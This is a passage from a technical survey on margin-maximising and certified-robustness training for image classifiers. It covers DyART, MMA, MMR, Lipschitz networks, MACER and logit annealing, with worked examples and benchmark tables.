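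The other released MMA networks lost less accuracy under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the attack lowered the accuracy of a network with a cap of 1.0 only from 66.18% to 66.09%. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, it lowered an MMA network's accuracy from 92.59% to 91.40%, still above the 88.50% of Mądry and colleagues' network. In late 2020, the leaderboard in RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* ranked MMA-32 33rd for ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, four places below Mądry and colleagues' network. It ranked the ℓ2 network last of the eight defences listed for that norm.

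## Dynamics-aware robust training: giving small margins more weight

MMA computes an update for each example's margin separately and sums them. Xu and colleagues object that these updates can conflict, because all the examples share one decision boundary and moving it away from one vulnerable example can move it closer to another. Their alternative, Dynamics-aware Robust Training (DyART), also searches for the boundary point nearest each example but gives small margins more weight than large ones.

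### The speed of the boundary

Xu and colleagues treat training as a continuous process in which the weights θ change at a velocity θ′. The speed of the boundary relative to an example x is the rate at which the margin R(x) grows. A negative speed means that the boundary is approaching the example. For a correctly classified example,

s(x) = ∇_θφ(x̂)·θ′ / ‖∇ₓφ(x̂)‖_q

where φ is the logit margin, x̂ is the nearest boundary point and ‖·‖_q is the dual of the norm that measures the attack. The numerator is the rate at which training raises the logit margin at x̂. The denominator converts this rate into a distance, since the boundary has to move less where the logit margin is steep.

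A linear classifier with two inputs shows how a conflict arises. Let the score be w·x with w = (3, 4), and take two examples of the positive class, A = (2, 1) and B = (1, 3). If training changes w at velocity (1, −1), the formula gives these ℓ∞ results (own calculation):

| Example | Margin | Nearest boundary point | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10/7 ≈ 1.43 | (4/7, −3/7) | +1/7 |
| B | 15/7 ≈ 2.14 | (−8/7, 6/7) | −2/7 |

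The boundary is a line through the origin, so training can only rotate it. Every small rotation widens one margin and narrows the other, and B's margin changes twice as fast as A's. An update that maximises the plain average would therefore widen B's margin and narrow that of A, the more vulnerable example.

To find out how common such conflicts are, Xu and colleagues computed the speeds produced by a step of adversarial training on two CIFAR-10 networks. Points with margins below 8/255 most need protection, because an attacker with the usual budget can already flip them. Of these points, 28.8% had a negative speed on one network and 29.4% on the other, meaning that adversarial training was moving the boundary towards them.

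These percentages describe single moments in training. A point that loses margin in one step may regain it in the next, so the percentages do not imply that more than a quarter of the vulnerable points end up with smaller margins. The sign of a speed can also be wrong if the search misses the nearest boundary point and finds another.

### A convex cost below a threshold

DyART assigns each correctly classified example the cost

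h(R) = exp(−αR) / α if R < γ, and 0 otherwise

and adds λ times the average cost to the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The threshold γ acts as a cap. Below it, the cost falls as the margin grows, at a rate of exp(−αR). Because the curve is convex, this rate is highest for the smallest margins.

In the example, an update that adds one unit to A's margin takes two from B's. With both margins below the threshold, the update reduces the total loss if exp(−αR_A) exceeds 2·exp(−αR_B). The margins differ by 5/7, so α must be greater than about 0.97. At α = 0.5 the update increases the loss and also lowers the plain average margin, but at α = 2 it reduces the loss (own calculation). More generally, adding one unit to a small margin R_A reduces the loss if it takes fewer than exp(α(R_B − R_A)) units from a larger margin R_B.

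In practice, Xu and colleagues chose such a small α that the weights are almost equal. Brooks and colleagues list their settings as α = 3, γ = 16/255 and λ = 1,000. An example on the boundary then has a weight of 1, one with a margin of 8/255 has 0.91, and one just below the threshold γ has 0.83. Among examples below the threshold, the largest weight is at most 1.21 times the smallest (own calculation). The exponential penalty in Deep Defense is far steeper.

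An experiment in Xu and colleagues' appendix confirms that the exponential contributes little. They also trained with α = 0, which weights all margins below the threshold equally. Robust accuracy at 8/255 was 54.78% and 54.69% for the two settings. With α = 0 the penalty is a capped average, like MMA's. Most of DyART's preference for small margins thus comes from the threshold, which gives no weight to examples beyond 16/255. Any advantage over MMA must come mainly from other parts of the method, such as its gradient.

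The penalty also jumps at the boundary. It is 1/α for a barely correct example and zero for a misclassified one, so it is highest just before an example crosses into the wrong class. Gradient descent does not respond to the jump because it uses only the slope on either side. Once an example is misclassified, only the cross-entropy loss can move it back to the correct side.

### The gradient and the soft boundary

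The speed formula also gives the training gradient:

∇_θh(R) = −exp(−αR) · ∇_θφ(x̂) / ‖∇ₓφ(x̂)‖_q

Apart from the factor −exp(−αR), this is the margin gradient that Ding and colleagues derived. DyART keeps the denominator, which MMA's algorithm omits.

Finding x̂ is the most computationally demanding step. Xu and colleagues use FAB, one of the attacks in AutoAttack. At every iteration, FAB approximates the boundary with each rival class by a flat surface, which requires a separate gradient for each class. CIFAR-10 has nine rival classes per image, but with hundreds of classes the search would be impractical during training.

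DyART therefore combines all the rivals into one smooth function:

φ_soft(x) = f_y(x) − (1/β) · log Σ_{k≠y} exp(β·f_k(x))

The soft boundary is the set where this function is zero, and each FAB iteration now needs only one gradient. MMA's soft loss is the same function with β = 1 and the sign reversed. As in MMA, the soft boundary is never further from a correctly classified image than the real boundary is.

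A larger β brings the soft boundary closer to the real one, but it also makes φ_soft change more abruptly when the highest-scoring wrong class changes. With ten classes, DyART's β = 5 reduces the largest possible gap between φ_soft and the true logit margin to about 0.44, a fifth of MMA's (own calculation).

The search remains slow even with the soft boundary. Xu and colleagues measured 1,171 milliseconds for a DyART training step, about 2.2 times the 531 milliseconds for a step of adversarial training.

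### Burn-in and the remaining conflicts

The penalty covers only correctly classified examples, and an untrained network has few of them. DyART therefore begins with a burn-in period of training on clean images with cross-entropy alone. Some of the learning rates that Xu and colleagues tried for this period led to failed runs.

DyART reduced the share of negative speeds from 29.2% with adversarial training to 15.3%. This supports the claim that it reduces conflicts, but the comparison changes the whole training method. The exponential weights are nearly equal, so they probably explain little of the improvement. Other possible causes are using each example's own boundary point and excluding examples that already have wide margins (own inference).

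The negative speeds never disappeared during training. Some conflicts may be unavoidable, as with A and B, where no update can widen both margins. A deep network can bend its boundary far more freely, but its capacity is limited, and every update changes weights that all the examples share.

### Other ways of favouring vulnerable examples

Adversarial training can also give more weight to examples near the boundary. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), or GAIRAT, counts how many PGD steps an image withstands before its predicted label changes, and gives images that withstand more steps less weight in the loss. The weighting starts after a burn-in period of 30 epochs.

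A change to the attack removed much of GAIRAT's apparent advantage. Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, multiplied the network's logits by 10 before computing the attack's loss. GAIRAT's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of PGD fell from 53.8% to 43.9%. For a network with ordinary adversarial training, the same change weakened the attack, and accuracy rose from 46.7% to 52.6%.

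This form of gradient masking differs from the one that very large logits cause. When the logits are close together, the cross-entropy gradient mixes directions towards many wrong classes. Multiplying the logits by 10 concentrates the gradient on the wrong class with the highest logit (own inference). Running PGD for 200 steps with a small step size had not revealed the problem, because it hardly lowered GAIRAT's accuracy.

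Giving more weight to images near the decision boundary has also reduced the computation needed for adversarial training. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) generates PGD examples for only part of each batch, and the smaller the absolute value of an image's classifier margin, the more likely the image is to be selected. Because the method ignores the margin's sign, it is as likely to choose slightly misclassified images as barely correct ones, whereas DyART's penalty excludes all misclassified images.

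Some evidence suggests that training should put less pressure on hard examples. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, studied adversarial training with one-step attacks. They divided each batch of 128 images into 32 groups by the network's confidence and changed the perturbation budget for one group at a time. Lowering the budget from 8/255 to 4/255 for the least confident group raised clean accuracy by 1.06 percentage points and accuracy under 10-step PGD by 0.47 points. Raising the budget for low-confidence images could cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the network resists the training attack but loses its robustness to others.

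Most of the least confident images were misclassified, so the result is compatible with DyART, which does not try to widen the margins of misclassified images. It is a reason not to simply give the most weight to the hardest examples. The experiments used a one-step training attack, which is especially prone to this kind of collapse, and the effect may be weaker with a multi-step attack.

### The 2025 component study

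DyART differs from the large-margin loss of Elsayed and colleagues in several ways. Brooks and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these differences by adding parts of DyART to the large-margin loss. They used VGG-16, a convolutional network with 16 weight layers, on CIFAR-10, and tested it against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255.

They simplified both methods. Their large-margin loss applies only to the input and considers only the highest-scoring rival class. Their DyART leaves out weight averaging and the 10 million synthetic images that contributed to Xu and colleagues' benchmark scores. They trained on 45,000 images, kept 5,000 for validation, and used accuracy on 1,024 PGD-perturbed validation images to decide when to stop training early.

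The variants add these components:

- Burn-in starts with ordinary training and introduces the margin penalty later.
- The exponential cost replaces the large-margin hinge and ignores misclassified images. Brooks and colleagues tested it together with burn-in, at λ = 25 and λ = 1,000.
- FAB replaces the first-order estimate of the distance.
- The soft boundary makes the FAB search cheaper.

For each method they reported the model with the highest clean accuracy and the model with the highest accuracy under APGD-CE, AutoAttack's automatic PGD on the cross-entropy loss. The models with the highest APGD-CE accuracy had these test results, in percent:

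| Training | Clean | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Large-margin loss | 87.35 | 14.29 | 0 |
| With burn-in | 86.44 | 27.64 | 0 |
| With burn-in and exponential cost, λ = 25 | 85.15 | 26.78 | 0 |
| With burn-in and exponential cost, λ = 1,000 | 83.60 | 49.26 | 0.13 |
| With FAB | 85.24 | 5.40 | 0 |
| With FAB and soft boundary | 85.26 | 25.70 | 0 |
| DyART | 72.81 | 33.52 | 33.24 |

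DyART is more robust under AutoAttack than the large-margin loss with burn-in and a strong exponential penalty, although the large-margin loss has higher clean accuracy and appears much more robust under APGD-CE. Of the images still classified correctly under APGD-CE, AutoAttack's other attacks fooled the large-margin network on 99.7% and DyART on 0.8% (own calculation).

A gap of 49 percentage points is strong evidence of gradient masking. Croce and Hein had also found gradient masking in neural level sets, another method that enlarges margins. Brooks and colleagues do not report the size of their networks' logits or the results of the other attacks in AutoAttack, so the cause in their experiment is less certain.

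The AutoAttack results also undermine the study's case for burn-in and a heavier penalty on small margins. Brooks and colleagues recommend both because they raised accuracy under APGD-CE, but none of the large-margin variants kept more than 0.13% accuracy under AutoAttack. The higher APGD-CE scores may therefore reflect more masking rather than greater robustness.

Even the exponential cost's improvement under APGD-CE can be explained more simply by a larger λ. At λ = 25, adding the exponential to burn-in slightly lowered accuracy, from 27.64% to 26.78%. The large increase came when λ rose 40-fold, to 1,000. If Brooks and colleagues kept DyART's α and threshold, the exponential weights differed by at most 21%, so the strength of the penalty must have mattered far more than its shape (own inference). Testing the original hinge at λ = 1,000 would have settled this, but the study does not include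 that test.

### Correct gradients and accurate distances

Brooks and colleagues suspect that DyART remains robust under AutoAttack because it calculates the gradient of the margin more accurately. They state this more firmly in their conclusion, adding that calculating the distance more accurately does not necessarily help. The mathematics makes their explanation plausible.

The large-margin loss treats the denominator of its distance estimate as a constant, so below the cap its update follows ∇_θφ(x) / ‖∇ₓφ(x)‖_q. This is DyART's expression, evaluated at the image x instead of the boundary point x̂. On a linear classifier the distance estimate is exact, but the update does not follow the true margin gradient. In example A, the update follows (2/7, 1/7), while the true gradient is (4/49, −3/49) (own calculation).

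This difference explains how masking could develop. The large-margin update tends to increase the logits, whereas the true margin gradient does not, because rescaling the logits does not move the boundary. DyART's soft boundary leaves a small push towards larger logits, which shrinks as β increases (own derivation). Raising λ to 1,000 would make the push in the large-margin loss 40 times stronger, and large logits can cause attacks that use the cross-entropy loss to fail.

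In DyART's update, an accurate boundary point matters much more than a precise distance, because the boundary point determines the update's direction. The distance only sets the weight exp(−αR) and determines whether the example is below the threshold. With α = 3, an error of 4/255 in the distance changes the weight by about 5% (own calculation). Replacing the first-order estimate of the distance with FAB's may therefore not help if the gradient is still wrong.

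But a good gradient still depends on a good search, because DyART, like MMA, moves whichever part of the boundary the search finds. The results therefore don't justify replacing FAB with a rougher method. They suggest that the search is worth the computation only if training uses the boundary point it finds as well as the distance to it.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of the gradient, because the FAB variants also had no burn-in and no exponential cost, and no variant combined all of DyART's other components with the simpler gradient. Brooks and colleagues also do not explain how they differentiated the distance in the FAB variants. The distance from x to a fixed point does not depend on the weights, so a training gradient has to account for how x̂ moves as the weights change.

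Using the correct gradient does not guarantee robustness. The DyART model with the highest clean accuracy classified 84.89% of unaltered test images correctly and 18.77% under APGD-CE, but only 0.01% under AutoAttack. It used the same loss and gradient formula as the robust model, so the outcome also depends on training settings such as the learning rate and batch size, or on when training stops.

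DyART made the model more robust but lowered its clean accuracy by 16.4 percentage points relative to ordinary training. The large λ may be partly responsible. Widening the average margin of the correctly classified images by 1/255 lowers the penalty by 3.2 to 3.9, while guessing uniformly among ten classes gives a cross-entropy of only 2.3 (own calculation). With these weights, a small gain in margin can offset the loss from many errors.

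How far these findings extend to other networks is uncertain. Brooks and colleagues chose VGG-16 because the larger networks of the original papers required too much computation to train, and they report no repeated runs with different random seeds. They also searched over learning rates and batch sizes for DyART, but for most variants of the large-margin loss they kept inherited settings and retuned only the learning rate. The large differences under AutoAttack are unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller ones under APGD-CE could be.

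The study also did not test an adversarially trained VGG-16. DyART's 33.24% shows that it made this network more robust than the large-margin variants did, but we don't know whether adversarial training would have achieved the same with fewer drawbacks.

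## Penalties on a distance that can be proved

The large-margin networks that Brooks and colleagues trained kept up to 49% accuracy under one attack and almost none under AutoAttack. A training method can rule out such overestimates of robustness by rewarding a certified radius, which is provably no larger than the true margin. Certified accuracy at a given budget is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius at least that large. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas an attack gives only an upper bound. However, the certified radius may be much smaller than the true margin, and most work on these methods tries to narrow that gap.

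### The edge of the linear region

The first-order estimate of the margin is exact for a ReLU network if no unit switches on or off before the boundary. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, turned this condition into a guarantee. Around an image x, the network is linear up to the nearest point where some unit switches. Within that region, the input to unit j is a linear function v_j·x + a_j, so the distance to the region's edge has a closed form:

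d_B(x) = min over units j of |v_j·x + a_j| / ‖v_j‖_q

As before, ‖·‖_q is the dual of the norm used to measure the attack. Let d̃ be the first-order estimate of the distance to the nearest rival class. For a correctly classified image, the margin equals d̃ if d̃ ≤ d_B, because the decision boundary then lies inside the region where the estimate is exact. Otherwise the margin is at least d_B, because the region contains no point of the decision boundary closer than d_B.

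Suppose the logit gap at a one-dimensional input x is x + 1 − 3·max(0, 2 − x), which has a kink at x = 2. At x = 3, the first-order estimate is 4, but the true distance is 1.75 because the gap falls more steeply below the kink. The guarantee is 1, the distance to the kink. At x = 1.5, the estimate of 0.25 is smaller than the distance to the kink, so it is exact (own calculation).

The maximum-margin regulariser (MMR) adds a hinge for each distance to the cross-entropy loss:

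max(0, 1 − d_B/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d̃/γ_D)

The constants γ_B and γ_D act as caps. The left-hand hinge pushes the region's edge away from the example. The right-hand hinge closely resembles the large-margin loss of Elsayed and colleagues and, like that loss, penalises misclassified examples. In practice, Croce and colleagues average each hinge over several of the nearest surfaces and reduce the number of surfaces during training.

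The left-hand hinge greatly increases the distance that can be proved but has little effect on the distance measured by attack. On an MNIST network with one hidden layer, removing the hinge cut the mean provable distance from 0.69 to 0.35, while the mean distance found by Carlini and Wagner's attack stayed at 1.69. As with the large-margin loss, penalising d̃ alone does not ensure that d̃ is accurate.

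Croce and colleagues tested convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual size. To certify robustness, they used two stronger methods from other researchers, one of which does an exact search over the patterns of active units. The table converts their error rates to accuracies in percent. True robust accuracy lies between the last two columns.

| Training | Clean | Certified | Under attack |
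|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.4 | 0 | 9.0 |
| Adversarial training | 73.0 | 11.5 | 47.5 |
| Wong and Kolter's provable loss | 61.1 | 52.0 | 53.4 |
| MMR | 65.4 | 39.0 | 42.5 |
| MMR with adversarial training | 64.6 | 45.8 | 52.1 |

MMR lowers clean accuracy by ten points but makes most of the remaining robustness provable. Wong and Kolter's method, which trains directly on a provable bound on the loss, certifies more images but has lower clean accuracy. Adversarial training withstands attacks better than MMR alone, but hardly any of its robustness can be certified.

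MMR's own bound works best on small networks. On traffic signs, it gave the exact margin for 99.97% of test images when the network had one fully connected hidden layer, but for none when the network was convolutional. One likely reason is that a network with more units has more surfaces near each image.

The exact margins also provide a rare way to check how close attacks come to the shortest adversarial perturbation. For 18.5% of the traffic-sign images, Carlini and Wagner's attack found a perturbation at least 10% longer than the shortest one, and in the worst case it was 235% longer.

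### Networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1

If we build a network so that its outputs can never move further than its inputs, the logits themselves give a certificate. Suppose the whole vector of logits has Lipschitz constant 1 in the ℓ2 norm. The gap between two logits is the product of that vector with one containing a single 1, a single −1 and zeros, which has length √2. A change of length δ in the input therefore changes the gap by at most √2·δ, so

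certified radius = (z_y − max_{k≠y} z_k) / √2

A logit gap of 0.7 certifies a radius of about 0.49. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that the certificate takes a single forward pass. Under most of the earlier penalties, a network can enlarge its logits without limit by rescaling its weights. The constraint prevents this by fixing the scale.

The constraint must hold exactly, whereas Wu and Yu's orthogonality penalty only encourages it. The constraint also makes training harder, because a layer with Lipschitz constant 1 can shrink gradients but never enlarge them, so little may be left after many layers. Designers therefore use orthogonal layers, which preserve length, and replace ReLU with activations such as MaxMin, which sorts values in pairs and discards nothing.

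Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100*, relaxed the constraint on the last layer. They divided each logit gap by ‖w_y − w_k‖, the distance between the two classes' weight vectors. This gives the feature-space margin, which is a valid certificate here because the features have Lipschitz constant 1. The change raised both clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-100, where requiring 100 orthogonal weight vectors had been a serious restriction.

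### Certificate regularisation

Cross-entropy gives little reward for widening a gap that is already comfortable. Singla and colleagues therefore subtract the certified radius from the loss:

minimise (1/n) Σ [ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) − γ · max(0, Mᵢ/√2) ]

where Mᵢ is the logit margin. In the common template this is ψ(d) = −max(d, 0), an average with no cap and no reward for misclassified examples. They had first tried the signed version, but it put so much pressure on misclassified examples that the certificates of correct ones stayed small.

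The effect is clearest when the rest of the network stays the same. For a 15-layer network on CIFAR-10, the accuracies in percent were:

| Training | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.41 | 61.92 | 45.60 | 31.10 |
| With certificate regularisation | 76.39 | 62.96 | 48.47 | 35.47 |

These ℓ2 budgets are about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. The regulariser lowers clean accuracy by one point and raises certified accuracy at the three budgets by 1.0, 2.9 and 4.4 points. The paper's headline gain of 5.81 points also includes the effect of a new activation function. If accuracy is plotted against radius and the values are joined with straight lines, the area under the curve is 0.228 for cross-entropy and 0.236 with the regulariser, so the mean certified radius, capped at 108/255, grows by about 3.5% (own calculation). Most of the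 gain is on images that already had fairly large radii.

### The Kantorovich–Rubinstein term and its ceiling

Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving robustness in classification using optimal transport with hinge regularization*, used a linear average-margin term in networks with Lipschitz constant 1. For two classes and a single score f(x), they minimise

E₋[f(x)] − E₊[f(x)] + λ · E[max(0, 1 − y·f(x))]

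where E₊ and E₋ are averages over the positive and negative class. With balanced classes, the first two terms equal −2 times the average of y·f(x), which is Olfat and Aswani's linear term. Taking the average within each class also avoids the problem that their term has with unequal classes. Since f has Lipschitz constant 1, |f(x)| is a lower bound on the distance to the boundary.

The two linear terms come from optimal transport. The Wasserstein-1 distance W₁ between two classes is the smallest average distance we must move the examples of one class to match the distribution of the other. By Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, W₁ is also the largest value of E₊[f] − E₋[f] over all functions f with Lipschitz constant 1. Training on the linear terms alone therefore estimates W₁.

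This leads to a ceiling on the average signed margin of any classifier, not only of Lipschitz networks (own derivation). Pair a positive example x with a negative example z, and consider the sum of their margins:

- If the classifier gets both right, the straight line between them crosses the boundary at some point b. The margins are at most ‖x − b‖ and ‖z − b‖, which add up to ‖x − z‖.
- If it gets one right and one wrong, both lie on the same side. The sum is the difference between their distances to the boundary, which is at most ‖x − z‖ by the triangle inequality.
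- If it gets both wrong, both margins are negative.

The sum never exceeds ‖x − z‖. With balanced classes, we can pair all the examples in the way that makes the average distance between partners smallest, and that average is W₁. Hence

average signed margin ≤ W₁ / 2

W₁ must use the same norm as the margins, and the classifier must have a boundary, because without one the margins are infinite. In Olfat and Aswani's worked example, W₁ is 11 over the whole distribution and the ceiling is 5.5. The vertical boundary reaches it exactly, their average-margin SVM reaches 5.41, and the ordinary SVM reaches 2.46 (own calculation).

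Reaching the ceiling does not guarantee accuracy. Take four points on a line, with negative examples at −10 and 1 and positive examples at 0 and 10. The cheapest pairing joins −10 to 0 and 1 to 10, so W₁ is 9.5 and the ceiling is 4.75. Classifier A has boundaries at −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 and gets every point right. Classifier B has a single boundary at 0.25 and gets the two middle points wrong. Their margins are (own calculation):

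| Point | Class | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | Negative | 9.5 | 10.25 |
| 0 | Positive | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 1 | Negative | 0.5 | −0.75 |
| 10 | Positive | 8.5 | 9.75 |
| Average signed margin | | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| Average with negative margins set to zero | | 4.75 | 5.00 |

Both classifiers reach the upper bound on the average signed margin, although one classifies every point correctly and the other only half. If negative margins are set to zero, the worse classifier scores higher than the better one and exceeds the bound, which holds only for signed margins. Also capping each margin at 1 puts the better classifier ahead, with an average of 0.75 against 0.50.

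Serrurier and colleagues saw the same failure on a toy data set of two interlocking crescents, where the linear terms alone gave poor accuracy although the classes were easy to separate. The hinge in their loss corrects this by penalising any score below 1. In the four-point example, the hinge averages 0.25 for classifier A and 0.75 for classifier B. They also proved that, for balanced classes more than 2ε apart, minimising the loss over functions with Lipschitz constant 1/ε gives a classifier that makes no errors.

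Their main experiments measure accuracy under attack. For detecting glasses in photographs of faces, the combined loss had 96.1% clean accuracy, and the hinge alone had 97.2% in a network of the same design. Under Carlini and Wagner's attack at an ℓ2 budget of 5, the combined loss had 56.4% accuracy and the hinge alone had 29.5%. The linear terms thus made the network considerably more robust but lowered clean accuracy by about one point. The certificates for these convolutional networks are only approximate because, as the paper acknowledges, the constant that normalises each convolution is not a strict upper bound. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) still used this type of loss, with experiments up to the scale of ImageNet.

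### MACER and randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, the majority vote over noisy copies of an input, gives a certificate for any network, however large its Lipschitz constant. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the network returns the true label with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, the certified ℓ2 radius is

(σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

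where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Evaluators often replace p_B with its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, which gives the simpler radius σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). As *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) explains, the simpler radius is never larger, and it certifies nothing when p_A is below one half. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.05, the two formulas give 0.73 and 0.64 (own calculation).

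Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, trained networks to maximise this radius. Counting votes provides no useful gradient, so they average the network's output probabilities over 16 noisy copies instead. To the cross-entropy of these averages they add, for each correctly classified image,

λ · max(0, r_max − r(x))

where r(x) is the radius computed from the averaged probabilities. This is the same capped linear penalty as in MMA, with a certified radius in place of a distance found by attack. The cap mainly keeps training stable, because the slope of Φ⁻¹ becomes enormous as p_A approaches 1. It hardly restricts the average. With the published settings r_max is 4σ, while the usual certification procedure with 100,000 noisy copies cannot certify more than about 3.8σ (own calculation).

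Zhai and colleagues compared MACER with training on noisy images alone and with SmoothAdv, which applies adversarial training to the smoothed classifier. Sun and colleagues later tested all three again. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies in percent at σ = 0.25, with the average certified radius (ACR) in the last column:

| Test | Training | Clean | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.50 | Radius 0.75 | ACR |
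|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Noise only | 75 | 60 | 43 | 26 | 0.416 |
| Original | SmoothAdv | 74 | 67 | 57 | 47 | 0.538 |
| Original | MACER | 81 | 71 | 59 | 43 | 0.556 |
| Later | Noise only | 81.3 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 32.4 | 0.486 |
| Later | SmoothAdv | 73.4 | 65.6 | 57.0 | 47.5 | 0.544 |
| Later | MACER | 78.7 | 68.3 | 55.9 | 40.8 | 0.529 |

In the later test, MACER no longer leads SmoothAdv in average radius, including at σ = 0.5 and σ = 1. Its lead over training with noise alone also shrinks, probably in part because the later baseline trained on four noisy copies of each image. MACER still trains faster than SmoothAdv because it needs no attack, taking 118 hours on ImageNet compared with 193.

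Unlike the guarantee of a Lipschitz network, this one holds only with a stated confidence, usually 99.9%, because the procedure estimates p_A from samples. Each certificate also needs about 100,000 evaluations of the network instead of one.

### What raises the average certified radius

Besides the trivial classifier with a large average radius, Sun and colleagues found a problem that affects realistic classifiers, which is that the radius grows unevenly with p_A. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius from about 2.3σ to 3.0σ, as much as raising p_A from 0 to 0.76. Increases in p_A that leave it below one half add nothing to the radius. A training method can therefore raise the average most by increasing p_A on images that the network already classifies reliably.

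Methods with a high ACR seem to work this way. On CIFAR-10, they leave more images with p_A near 0 and more with p_A near 1 than noise training does. Sun and colleagues also compared the average gradient that easy images (p_A above one half) and hard images contribute to training. The ratio of easy to hard was 0.45 for noise training and 4.28 for CAT-RS, which had the highest ACR of the methods they measured.

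They then tried to raise the average deliberately by modifying noise training. They discarded hard images after a warm-up period, sampled easy images more often, and searched for noise that fooled the network on easy images. At σ = 0.5 this gave an ACR of 0.760, compared with 0.757 for CAT-RS and 0.562 for noise training. Clean accuracy was 59.3%, more than nine points lower than with noise training.

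The criticism of how robustness is measured is convincing, but the gains are still real. At a radius of 1.0, the same recipe certified 38.9% of images, compared with 23.7% for noise training. Sun and colleagues agree that the field has made progress at large radii. Discarding hard images could also help on its own. At σ = 0.5, it raised clean accuracy from 65.7% to 68.4% and improved certified accuracy at every radius tested. Some images may be impossible to classify under so much noise, and a network with limited capacity may do better without them (own inference). At σ = 1, however, discarding hard images lowered clean accuracy by almost five points.

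Sun and colleagues recommend reporting either certified accuracy at each radius, using the best σ for that radius, or the whole distribution of p_A. By the area identity, the first option amounts to publishing the certified-accuracy curve instead of the area under it.

The steepness of Φ⁻¹ is specific to smoothing. In a Lipschitz network the certified radius is proportional to the logit margin, so an extra unit of margin raises an uncapped average by the same amount for every correctly classified image. Easy images still have more influence than they would under cross-entropy.

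### Logit annealing

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, object that certificate regularisation has a gradient that jumps when an example crosses the boundary, that it dominates training on high-confidence examples, and that it makes the network give up clean accuracy for larger margins. On the second objection, the gradient's behaviour depends on the scale. It grows without limit with respect to the true class's probability but is constant with respect to the logits. Even on the logit scale, the regulariser supplies nearly all the gradient on confident examples, because the cross-entropy gradient fades towards zero (own derivation).

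They argue that a Lipschitz network has too little capacity to give every example a large margin. Their theoretical support for this is weak. It rests on a lower bound on the training margin loss, and with the published estimate of the network's complexity, that bound is informative only if the cap is more than twice the average image norm. A CIFAR-10 image with typical pixel values of 0.5 has a norm of about 28, so the cap would have to be above about 55 (own calculation). The experiments are more persuasive, since no training example had a logit margin above 2.0 even when they gave the regulariser more weight. For two classes, the Wasserstein ceiling also limits the average margin, whatever the network's capacity.

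Their replacement for cross-entropy, the logit annealing loss, is

−T · (1 − p_y)^β · log p_y

where p_y is the true class's probability after subtracting an offset ξ from its logit and dividing all the logits by T. The offset demands a margin even from correctly classified examples. The factor (1 − p_y)^β then removes the pressure once the margin is large enough. With two classes and the published settings T = 0.75, ξ = 2 and β = 5, the loss is 1.47 at a logit margin of 0, 0.36 at 1 and 0.016 at 2 (own calculation). It works as a soft cap, much like the exponential penalty in Deep Defense.

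On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with certificate regularisation and 0.284 with logit annealing. Certificate regularisation spread the radii most widely, with a variance of 0.100 against 0.080 for logit annealing. We would expect this spread if the uncapped reward favours a minority of easy images.

Lai and colleagues also trained their own Lipschitz network, BRONet, with and without the new loss. The accuracies in percent, without extra training data, were:

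| Data and network | Loss | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, medium | Cross-entropy | 80.5 | 68.9 | 56.3 | 42.7 |
| CIFAR-10, medium | Logit annealing | 81.2 | 69.7 | 55.6 | 40.7 |
| CIFAR-10, large | Cross-entropy | 81.0 | 70.2 | 57.1 | 43.0 |
| CIFAR-10, large | Logit annealing | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| ImageNet | Cross-entropy | 48.8 | 36.4 | 25.8 | 17.5 |
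| ImageNet | Logit annealing | 49.3 | 37.6 | 27.9 | 19.6 |

The logit annealing loss raises certified accuracy at every radius on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 its main effect is to raise accuracy at small radii and lower it at large ones. The area under the medium network's curve up to 108/255 is 0.264 with cross-entropy and 0.263 with logit annealing (own calculation), so the average certified radius within that range hardly changes.

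### The best certified results of 2025 and 2026

According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), randomised smoothing and Lipschitz networks are the leading approaches to certified ℓ2 robustness. Extra data has improved Lipschitz networks considerably. With four million synthetic images, BRONet with logit annealing reached 87.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and certified accuracies of 78.3%, 67.4% and 54.5% at the three usual perturbation budgets. On ImageNet, two million synthetic images raised its clean accuracy to 52.3% and its certified accuracies to 40.7%, 30.3% and 21.6%.

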